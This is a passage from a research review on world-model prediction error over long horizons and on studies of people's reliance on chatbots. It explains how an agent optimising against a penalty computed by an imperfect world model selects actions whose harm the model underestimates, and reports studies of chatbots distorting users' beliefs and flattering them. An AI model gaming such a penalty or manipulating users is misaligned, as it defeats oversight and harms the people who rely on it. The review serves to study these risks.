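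*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in the real world. Its main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a continuous range, however narrow. The model is exploitable on such a set unless all the policies are equally good in the model, all are equally good in the real world, or the ranking of the policies is the same in both.

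The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises the real value fastest with the direction that raises the model's estimate fastest. If these directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy improves the estimate and worsens the real value, so the estimate and the real value rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout a region, the mathematical form of the value function implies that the rankings agree everywhere. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem.

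The theorem establishes that reversed pairs exist. It does not show that training will find them or that they matter, since many reversals are tiny. The paper therefore also asks when every reversal stays below a tolerance g, in the sense that the model and the world never both prefer opposite policies by more than g. With κ now the largest one-step error over all states and actions, this holds for effective horizons up to

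$$H_{safe} = \frac{(1+g)+\sqrt{(1-g)^2+4g/\kappa}}{2}$$

A rougher rule is the square root of g/κ. If the scheduling assistant's model has κ = 0.001 and the designer tolerates reversals worth one day of full influence, the safe horizon is about 33 days. If the designer tolerates ten days' worth, it is about 106 days. For an effective horizon of 2,600 days and a tolerance of one day, κ would have to be about one in seven million.

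The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. They also show that the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the value error. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, that limit is 6.2 out of 10.

Exploitation of prediction errors matters more for a penalty than for an ordinary forecast. When a world model computes the penalty, the agent does better by finding proposals whose effect on human influence the model underestimates. If the model tracks who accepts invitations but not who still reads the agenda, training will favour changes to the agenda. The errors are then no longer like random noise, because the agent's search has selected for them.

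*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a related 1976 warning by the economist Robert Lucas that rules based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the rules. Staff also adapt to a scheduling assistant, so a model of their behaviour fitted before the assistant arrived, or while they used an earlier version, may be out of date.

### What general agents must know about their world

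A more hopeful idea is that capable agents may already contain good world models, which designers could extract and use. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem of this kind. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a chain of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − φ times the best possible. They then show how to recover the probability P of any transition in the world from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

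$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\varphi)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot pursue together. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so a series of choices narrows down the transition probabilities. In a test world with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered these probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

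The theorem implies that an agent cannot become good at a wide range of long, multi-step tasks without learning how its world works. It implies much less about slow effects, because its horizon n counts sub-goals, not time, and an agent could complete a chain of 100 sub-goals in an afternoon. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With n = 100 and φ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.075 for a transition with a probability of one half, and 0.0047 for one with a probability of 0.001. The second error is nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the condition without knowing that the rare transition exists. To guarantee an estimate of a 0.001 probability to within a tenth of its value, the bound requires chains of about 222,000 sub-goals.

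Even an accurate recovered model predicts one step at a time, so the bounds above apply when someone uses it for a five-year rollout.

The theorem's assumptions also rule out the case at issue. Richens and colleagues assume a finite world with fixed transition probabilities, which the agent observes completely and in which every state can be reached from every other. A permanent loss of human influence by definition cannot be reversed, so it violates the last assumption. The assumptions of complete observation and fixed probabilities also fit poorly, because an organisation's habits are hard to observe and the way its staff respond to advice changes over time.

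*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though with a less accurate estimate, and to worlds that the agent observes only in part. But the recovery can fail when the agent receives too little information. If every state looks the same to the agent, for example, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can work them out from its behaviour. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about how staff habits change if an assistant sees the calendar but not those habits.

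Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal without having learned anything about the transition probabilities if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. No method can recover those probabilities from such an agent's policy. A scheduling assistant that plans within a single day looks further ahead than that, and may well know how one day's meetings unfold. But its task doesn't require it to know how a year of its proposals changes the people who receive them.

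## Measured prediction error in learned world models

The bounds on prediction error describe worst cases, so they don't determine how quickly a real model's predictions go wrong. Researchers have measured this for robots, simulated physics, generated video and the weather. The results vary greatly between systems, and between forecasts of particular events and forecasts of averages.

### Stable systems, unstable systems and robots

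Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict artificial systems whose stability they had chosen. At each step, the simulator multiplied a state of three numbers by a matrix, then added the effect of a random action and a little noise. Every eigenvalue of the matrix equalled ρ, which determines what eventually happens to a disturbance. At ρ = 0.5 the disturbance roughly halves at each step, at ρ just below 1 it hardly fades, and above 1 it grows. Over many steps, ρ has much the same role as the constant L in the bounds.

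Each network learned to predict one step ahead, and the researchers then tested it on longer rollouts. In stable systems the error soon leveled off. As ρ approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the error grew so fast that they could not plot it. More noise raised the level of the error but did not make the predictions diverge faster. Going from 3 variables to 81 raised the baseline error, but the error grew no faster as long as the researchers kept the overall strength of the dynamics fixed.

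A steady error can still be large. In a stable system, every trajectory ends up in the same region wherever it began, so even a poor model's error is limited to about the width of that region. On these systems, a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the neural networks. That model would be useless for a side-effect penalty, because it predicts the same future with and without any proposal, so every penalty would be zero.

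A process that takes years hardly changes in a day, so with daily steps its ρ is close to 1, the range where Lambert and colleagues found prediction hard. In the scheduling example, ρ is 0.999 with daily steps, about 0.97 with monthly steps and about 0.69 with yearly steps. Longer steps may therefore help, and some of the robot data support this. Lambert and colleagues used recordings of a real 27-gram drone, mostly from flights of one to five seconds. A model trained on lower-frequency recordings was more accurate over the same number of steps, although each step covered more time. However, longer steps leave fewer examples to learn from, since five years contain only 60 months.

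On many of the simulated robot tasks, the error also levelled off, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control. One-step predictions were most accurate where the training data was densest, which is a drawback for forecasts that go beyond the recorded levels of reliance.

### Newer models on longer rollouts

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four newer architectures on tasks with no randomness or hidden information. They were the recurrent model from DreamerV3, a widely used reinforcement-learning agent; a transformer; a diffusion model, which predicts by removing noise in stages; and MoSim, which learns equations for how fast the state changes. Each model was given 10 real steps and then predicted 90 more from its own output. The table gives the mean squared error on three of the tasks. Each task has its own units, so the figures are comparable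 only within a column.

| Model | Circular motion | Rotating body | Pong (video game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 0.978 | 0.023 | 546 |
| Diffusion model | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 333 |
| MoSim | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 | 2,684 |

MoSim's error was 15 times smaller than the next best model's on circular motion and about 9,000 times smaller on the rotating body. It was the worst model on Pong, probably because the state of the game changes abruptly. When Li and colleagues extended the rollouts, MoSim's predictions became unstable and its error grew exponentially. It computes each state only from the one before, so it has little means of correcting earlier errors. The other three models' total errors changed less with the horizon. Li and colleagues suspect that these models gradually lose the details of the trajectory and predict from general patterns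 in how such systems behave. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell because the object came to rest.

MoSim would have been the wrong choice for a five-year rollout of the physical tasks, but a designer who picked a model by its accuracy over a short test could easily have chosen it.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, tested how long a learned model can accurately predict the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system that produces irregular waves. They counted a forecast as valid until its error reached half the system's normal variation. A standard model that works on compressed states stayed valid for 3.87 time units, or about 39 steps. A forecast that assumes nothing changes stayed valid for 2.40 units.

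Standard training trains the part of the model that reconstructs observations only on compressed states close to real data, but in a long rollout the states drift away from that data. Shah and Shrestha added a term that runs the model on its own output for 128 steps during training and penalises the reconstruction error at every step. With the same number of parameters, the valid time rose to 6.97 units.

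For this system, a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 23.26 units, a period called the *Lyapunov time*. The better model's forecast lasted only 0.3 Lyapunov times, over which chaos multiplies a small error by about 1.35 on average. The model's own mistakes ended the forecast long before chaos would have, so there is room for improvement, and longer training kept helping up to the longest run tested. A simpler model that predicts the observations directly, and also trains on its own rollouts, reached 7.00 units, so most of the gain seems to come from training on rollouts.

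### Video models that lose their place

Some recent world models generate video that responds to a user's movements. In *WorldProbe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to steer the camera through scenes generated by ten of these models, in more than 1,600 rollouts of up to 180 seconds. A vision-language model graded sampled frames from 0 to 10 for geometry, objects and richness. The average score fell by 0.015 to 0.093 points per second, depending on the model, or about 0.9 to 5.6 points over a minute. Newer models generally maintained quality for longer, and many earlier ones collapsed abruptly.

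Image quality declined less than content. For one model, Matrix-Game 3.0, the image score rose slightly during the rollouts while the content score fell by 0.051 points a second. Consistency over time was weak for every model. When the camera returned to a place after at least eight seconds, the models' average scores for keeping it the same ranged from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 10. Their average scores for plausible change over time ranged from 2.5 to 5.2, because objects split, vanished or appeared twice. The model with the best memory score, AlayaWorld, also had the fastest decline in content. Testing only single frames would miss most of these failures.

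Developers often train such models on clips of a few seconds and then run them for minutes. *LongForcing* (2026) includes a proof that perfect agreement on every short window need not determine long-run behaviour. For example, suppose that on each of three days staff either accept or change the assistant's main proposal, and that on the first two days both outcomes are equally likely and independent. In one organisation, staff accept on the third day exactly when they did the same thing on the first two days, and in another, exactly when they did different things. In both organisations, any two consecutive days look like independent coin tosses, but no three-day record from one could have come from the other. A designer who validates a model only on single days or weeks therefore can't be sure of its behaviour over five years.

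*LongForcing* addresses the problem by supervising longer stretches of the model's own output, 321 frames instead of 81 in one comparison. This raised the score for following a user's actions in 60-second tests by 23.9 points. The longest runs lasted 24 hours, but the paper reports only sample images from them, without scores.

Keeping a long rollout accurate depends as much on recovering from mistakes as on avoiding them. *LongForcing* derives a limit on how much of a rollout is degraded. Suppose that in each block of steps a good rollout degrades with probability at most A, and a degraded one recovers with probability at least R. The chance that the rollout is degraded then settles at or below A/R. If A is 2% and R is 10%, the limit is 20%, however long the rollout. Two competing rates also determine the level at which reliance settles in Oberman's model.

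### Horizons in clock time

Weather forecasting offers the longest tests of whether models can predict particular events. AI models now do better than conventional numerical ones on standard measures for up to 15 days ahead. Forecasters have long put the limit of useful prediction at about two weeks, because small errors at small scales spread quickly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges that limit by adjusting the starting conditions of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting model, so that its forecasts match the real weather as closely as possible. The forecasts then stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept statistically significant skill for 33 days. The adjustment relied on the weather that actually occurred, so nobody could have made these forecasts in advance. The same starting conditions helped another model, Pangu-Weather, much less, so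 part of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses windows of up to 32 days, but its model's grid is too coarse for anything except large-scale weather.

The table compares these horizons with the scheduling assistant's five years.

| Test | Longest horizon | How many times longer five years is |
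|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues, real drone | 5 seconds | 32 million |
| Li and colleagues, 90 steps | 9 seconds, if a step is a tenth of a second | 18 million |
| *LongForcing*, scored tests | 60 seconds | 2.6 million |
| Wang and colleagues, generated video | 180 seconds | 880,000 |
| *LongForcing*, unscored runs | 24 hours | 1,825 |
| AI weather forecasts | 15 days | 122 |
| GraphCast, starting conditions fitted afterwards | 33 days | 55 |

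None of the learned models comes with a guarantee at these horizons. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) compares world models with an older engineering method that does provide guarantees, and puts that method's certified horizon at tens of seconds. Only tests support the longer horizons of learned models. Standard tests can also be very short. The default evaluation in *Nano World Models* (Huang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) shows the model one frame and scores its predictions of the next three.

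### Averages instead of trajectories

A penalty for lost influence requires a forecast of the average share of decisions that still depend on staff, not of who attends which meeting in the fourth year. Similarly, climate scientists can estimate how warm an average summer will be in ten years, even though they cannot predict the weather on a given day that far ahead.

*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years each, or 2,920 six-hour steps, which is more than the scheduling example needs. Some models blew up, with temperatures or other values growing exponentially. FourCastNet did so after eight or nine days, and GraphCast after 274 to 470 days, depending on the variable. Some drifted away from realistic values, and others lost the seasons. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but its surface temperatures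 stopped following the seasons after 181 days and it settled into a state that no longer changed. Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM remained stable and kept the seasonal cycle.

The researchers then ran the three stable models for ten years. The models produced plausible heatwaves and cold spells, though these tended to be milder and rarer than in the observed record. They succeeded because they pull almost any state back towards average weather. Aurora produced realistic weather even when started from a picture of a cat. When Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora with the weather of 1 January but gave it the date 1 June, it switched to June weather within days. When they held the date constant, the seasons disappeared.

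If a model of an organisation had the same property, it would return every state to normal and so forecast that the staff's habits recover whatever the assistant does. Its five-year forecast would be stable but would leave out the loss that the penalty should measure.

Short-term accuracy was only moderately related to how well a model reproduced the seasonal cycle. In further tests on a smaller version of Aurora, the coarsest setting (24-hour steps and 1.5-degree grid cells) reproduced the cycle best. Climate emulators, learned models meant to imitate the climate over long periods, use similarly coarse settings. *ArchesClimate* (Clyne, Couairon and colleagues, 2025) used one-month steps and got stable, physically consistent results for up to ten years. For several important variables, its emulator's simulations were interchangeable with those of the climate model it had learned from.

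The longest rollouts cover a century or more. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025), generative models trained on a simplified climate simulator stayed stable for 100 years, or 146,095 steps. Over the first ten years they drifted little from the simulator's average climate. Lehmann and colleagues cite stable rollouts of up to 1,000 years from another emulator, ACE2. They also cite NeuralGCM, which combines learned and physical components and stayed stable for 40 years from only 22 of 37 starting points.

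Averages are therefore predictable far beyond the limit for trajectories, but only under a condition that *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) states in general terms. On hard enough problems, emulators that take their own output as input eventually diverge, but long stable rollouts are possible if the system repeats itself, keeps constant statistics or settles down. Weather meets this condition because each year resembles the one before, but an organisation that is losing influence meets it only once the loss has finished.

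### Slow trends in a changing climate

Global warming is the closest well-measured case of a slow trend under large fluctuations, because it is small compared with the differences between seasons and years. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) had several AI climate models simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures. The models did about as well as a conventional physics-based model on the historical climate and its response to sea temperatures. But some underestimated the warming, and their predictions diverged in tests outside the range of the data. According to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), the models were trained on the years up to 2014, and these tests raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 or 4 degrees.

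The task was also easier than real forecasting, because the sea temperatures already contain the warming trend. The equivalent for the scheduling assistant would be to tell the model how much staff will rely on the assistant in each future year and ask it to predict the meetings.

The organisers left carbon dioxide out of the inputs. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) describes how this affected one emulator. An earlier version with carbon dioxide as an input reproduced the warming near the surface, but a later version without it had difficulty learning the trend. Carbon dioxide works as a shortcut, probably because it has risen almost every year, so a model can use it as a proxy for the date. A model of an organisation could use the number of months since the assistant arrived in the same way. It would reproduce the decline in influence so far, but it would predict the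 same decline with or without any particular proposal, so the penalty would again be zero. The emulator's developers reduced the problem by hiding some inputs at random during training, so that the model could not depend on any one of them. Combined with another adjustment, this improved its results on unfamiliar climates.

A penalty depends on how the system responds to an intervention, which is harder to learn than its usual state. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) explains that a climate emulator can produce stable rollouts with the right statistics and still have learned false causal links, which testing its response to an outside push can expose. The paper's own emulator, which has a proof of stability, accurately predicted the response to large outside changes. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*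 (2026) notes that such tests are still unusual. It applied an ocean emulator to conditions of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, and the emulator captured regional features of the temperature change in the upper ocean. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that a lower short-range error guarantees neither a smaller bias in the average climate nor a more accurate response, so ordinary forecast scores cannot replace these tests.

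Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, looked for a way to test models on long-term change without waiting for it. They first confirmed that the atmosphere differed more from that of 1979 to 1988 with each later period. They then trained up to 200 small neural networks to predict rainfall, once on the colder season and tested on the warmer one, and once on 1979 to 1988 and tested on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the networks that predicted rainfall better after the change of season also predicted it better after the forty-year change.

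Organisations might offer similar test cases, such as weeks when the assistant is out of service, or departments that adopted it years before others. The method works for climate because the laws of physics are the same in summer and winter. But nobody has shown that habits formed over five years follow the same rules as habits formed in the first few months.

### Predicting distant states directly

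To avoid compounding error, some researchers leave out the intermediate steps. A *geometric horizon model* takes the present state and an action and returns one state from a random moment in the future. Michael Janner and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 under the name γ-models. In the form given by *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), with a single discount factor, the model learns the distribution

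$$m(x \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \Pr(s_{k+1}=x \mid s,a)$$

Here s and a are the current state and action, and the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. A sample comes from the next step with probability 1 − γ, from the step after that with probability γ(1 − γ), and so on. On average, a sample is 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

This form suits a penalty because the discounted total of future human influence equals the average of r(x), the influence in state x, over the samples, divided by 1 − γ. A designer could draw samples with and without a proposal and compare the two averages. Estimating the penalty for one proposal would take 2.8 million single predictions, compared with about 5 billion predicted days using ordinary rollouts, if the effect size and the variation between samples were the same.

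The model can learn from records much shorter than its horizon. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, the training target is s′ with probability 1 − γ and otherwise a sample from the model's current prediction of what follows s′. Because the model learns partly from its own predictions, errors compound during training rather than during use. Each update multiplies the existing error by γ and adds a new fitting error, so a fitting error of ε per update can build up to ε/(1 − γ). That is 100ε for γ = 0.99, and about 2,600ε when γ is set so that an effect five years away gets half the weight of an immediate one.

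In *Temporal Difference Flows*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure of earlier geometric horizon models at long horizons to learning from the model's own guesses. Their training method produced accurate models at more than five times the horizon of previous ones. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) compares a geometric horizon model with an ordinary single-step model and reports that the ordinary model's errors compound. The comparison used γ = 0.99, which gives an average horizon of 100 steps, and capped the ordinary model's rollouts at 200 steps. An average horizon of five years in daily steps would be about 18 times as long as the one tested.

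Direct prediction has worked over years in at least one natural system. *Samudra 2* (2026) cites two studies, from 2019 and 2023, in which neural networks made skilful multi-year forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, without stepping through the months between. The networks could learn from many complete examples because El Niño has come back every few years for as long as people have kept records, but there are no earlier cycles of humans losing influence to AI assistants to learn from.

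### Language models as simulated people

Organisations consist of people, and some researchers now simulate people with language models. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a simulation of 19,235 such agents over 15 steps. The simulation can run two branches from the same starting point, one with an intervention and one without, which is the comparison a side-effect penalty requires. But according to the paper, the difference between the branches holds only under the model's assumptions, and claims about real effects require outside validation. The simulation needed about 275,000 calls to a language model, even though the researchers grouped similar agents together. At that rate, simulating five years in daily steps would take about 33 million calls per branch.

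*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared simulated groups with published experiments on people. One experiment was a public-goods game, in which four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a shared pool. Every point in the pool gives each player 0.4 points, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their points. People typically contribute about half their points at first and about 15% by the tenth round.

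Eight of eleven language models started within 10 percentage points of the human level, but none of them were that close by the tenth round. Seven models increased their contributions, three never changed, and the only one that declined had started far too low. In a much simpler model, where players contribute if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, following the human pattern closely. Simulated behaviour also changed with details that should not matter. In another game, swapping the order of the two listed actions cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same. A shift that large would hide any effect of a single scheduling proposal.

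Bin Tareaf used open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and only one of the twelve had training in step-by-step reasoning. The strongest models of 2026 might do better, but their scores would also be harder to interpret, because language models were trained on text about these famous experiments and may repeat the published results. Bin Tareaf checked for this by changing the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour was no longer the best choice. In a bargaining game changed this way, only the model with reasoning training set the right threshold for accepting offers.

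The failure in the public-goods game is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment. The models could reproduce how people behave at first but not how they change in response to one another, and a loss of influence consists of such changes. The success of the simpler model suggests that a few explicit rules about why people change, like Oberman's equation for reliance, may forecast slow change better than a detailed simulation. Testing either approach over five years would require records from organisations that used an assistant for that long and from similar ones that did not.

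## Studies of people using AI over weeks and months

Nobody has five years of records of people using chatbots, because ChatGPT became public in November 2022. Researchers have instead examined large collections of single conversations, run trials lasting from a few minutes to five weeks, and tested how well people work after losing access to an AI. Some studies measure how much people rely on AI, and others measure what people can still do without it.

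### One and a half million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* uses the largest collection of conversations, a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and another was David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for three kinds of distortion. In *reality distortion*, the AI leads someone to a false belief, for example by confirming that a neighbour is spying on them. In *value judgement distortion*, the person lets the AI decide what is right or who is to blame. In *action distortion*, the person hands over an action that should express their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that the AI wrote.

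The researchers graded each conversation's *potential* for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, because a transcript rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,000. The potential for reality distortion was graded severe in 0.076% of the whole sample, and the potential for the other two kinds was graded severe in 0.01% to 0.1%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

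The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had drafted. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, of action distortion in 0.018%, and of value judgement distortion in none. The true rates are probably higher, because few people go back to tell a chatbot about their regrets.

To check the grading, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three distortions and four related factors such as dependence and vulnerability. The model's grade matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to test rare categories. If the model wrongly graded 1% of the 110,000 conversations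 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.073%, nearly the 0.076% it found for reality distortion. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates. The contrast between topics is more reliable, since errors of 1% or 2% could not explain a gap between 8% and less than 1%.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in about 560,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. All three kinds of distortion potential became more common, especially after May 2025. By November 2025, about 5% of the rated conversations had mild potential for reality distortion, and in about 4% the user showed moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress. Signs of actual reality distortion reached about 1% in August 2025 and then partly declined.

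Personal topics became more common over the period, but the rates also rose within those topics, so the change of subject explains only part of the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, although the rise happened gradually over months. People may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models improved, fewer users may have left ratings to complain about simple failures, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of rated conversations.

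The average thumbs-up rate was about 80%. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential had a higher rate, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users regretted an action had a rate well below average. These ratings are consistent with the assumption in Oberman's model of an adviser that people who defer more also approve more. They support it only weakly, because a rating covers one conversation and distortion potential is not the same as reliance.

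Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them. The researchers tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over someone's judgement. Choosing the answer with the highest score barely changed how often the chatbot did so. Training with such a model would therefore probably not correct the problem.

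None of this shows that any one person lost influence, because the researchers did not link conversations by the same user. Suppose one group of users has distorting conversations 2% of the time and another group 10% of the time. If the second group's share of the ratings grows from 10% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 2.8% to 5.2%, even if neither group's behavior changes.

The definitions also leave out the loss in the scheduling example. *Who's in Charge?* does not count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Staff who stop checking sensible meeting proposals have no false beliefs or regrets, and the first model would probably have filtered out their conversations as ordinary office work.

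### Daily conversations for three to five weeks

Trials that follow the same people can show whether their reliance on AI changes. In one of the largest, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

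Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), explains that the task set a daily minimum and that participants received $100 for completing the study, so the steady use is not evidence that habits stay constant. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average after the first week was only 1.45.

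By the end, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more dependent on it and lonelier, and they socialised less. But Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign how long people used it, so people who were already lonely or dependent may have talked for longer. The comparisons between versions are more reliable. For the same amount of use, people in the two voice groups became less dependent than people who typed, though this advantage was smaller among heavy users. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the average effect of using one from other influences, such as the season.

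*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship by adjusting the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

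At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment grew over the same period. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones, though most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this pattern appears in one extra person for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

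One of their measures comes close to reliance as Oberman defines it. It combines three questions about whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice, and used information it had given them. People assigned to emotional topics scored higher than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on how much people wanted future AI companionship. After a month of daily conversations, people who had used warm versions of the AI wanted it 5.8 points more than people who had used cold versions. Either each session adds very little or the effect of one session fades within weeks. In both cases, a test of single sessions would miss the change.

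Flattery may also change whom people turn to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks and used a representative sample of Americans. By the end, people who talked to a sycophantic AI, which frequently affirmed their views, were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. The shift in where people seek advice is closer to a loss of human influence than a change in mood is, because it concerns whose advice shapes a person's decisions.

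### What people can do without the AI

Relying on an AI can be harmless if people could still manage without it, so their unaided ability matters too. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which 1,222 people worked on arithmetic and reading comprehension. After 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, those who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The researchers warn against assuming that this holds for all tasks.

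In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask a simulated AI for help in the second. They asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning people had still done themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had used an AI scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others scored about 67%. According to *Brainrot* (2026), the gap was widest among developers who used the AI passively, and the AI did not make them significantly faster.

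The programming study measured failure to learn a new skill, not loss of an existing one. The staff using the scheduling assistant could arrange meetings before they had it, but anyone hired later might never learn. An organisation could therefore lose the skill through staff turnover even if no one forgot it.

Results in education vary. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* cites a study of high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A more tutor-like version that guided students in steps partly prevented this. The paper also cites Barcaui (2025), who found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with the AI and showed no later loss of skill. An OECD review,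 cited in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), found that in several studies people did better while they had AI but had no advantage once they lost it, and sometimes did worse.

The best-known evidence that experienced people can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at several hospitals. Before the hospitals introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. If the loss is real, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients than before.

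*Brainrot* describes these procedures as randomly assigned to AI or no AI, but the comparison is not a randomised test of skill loss, because the doctors who worked without AI after its introduction had been exposed to it in their other procedures. Different patients, busier clinics or other changes over time could explain some of the fall. The figures also cannot show whether the doctors would regain their old detection rate if the hospitals removed the AI.

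Researchers have seldom measured skill repeatedly over weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions one attempt, a four-week dialogue study by Rani and colleagues (2026). Participants' accuracy on new questions right after using the AI declined from week to week, while their accuracy before using it did not detectably improve. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the decline could reflect boredom or harder questions.

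### Stopping for two weeks, and a year later

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon randomly assigned 625 established American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

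The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in the number of people they met each day was still growing when the break ended. In open answers, 7.7% of the two-week group described turning to friends, family or colleagues for help they would have sought from the AI. Time spent working did not change significantly.

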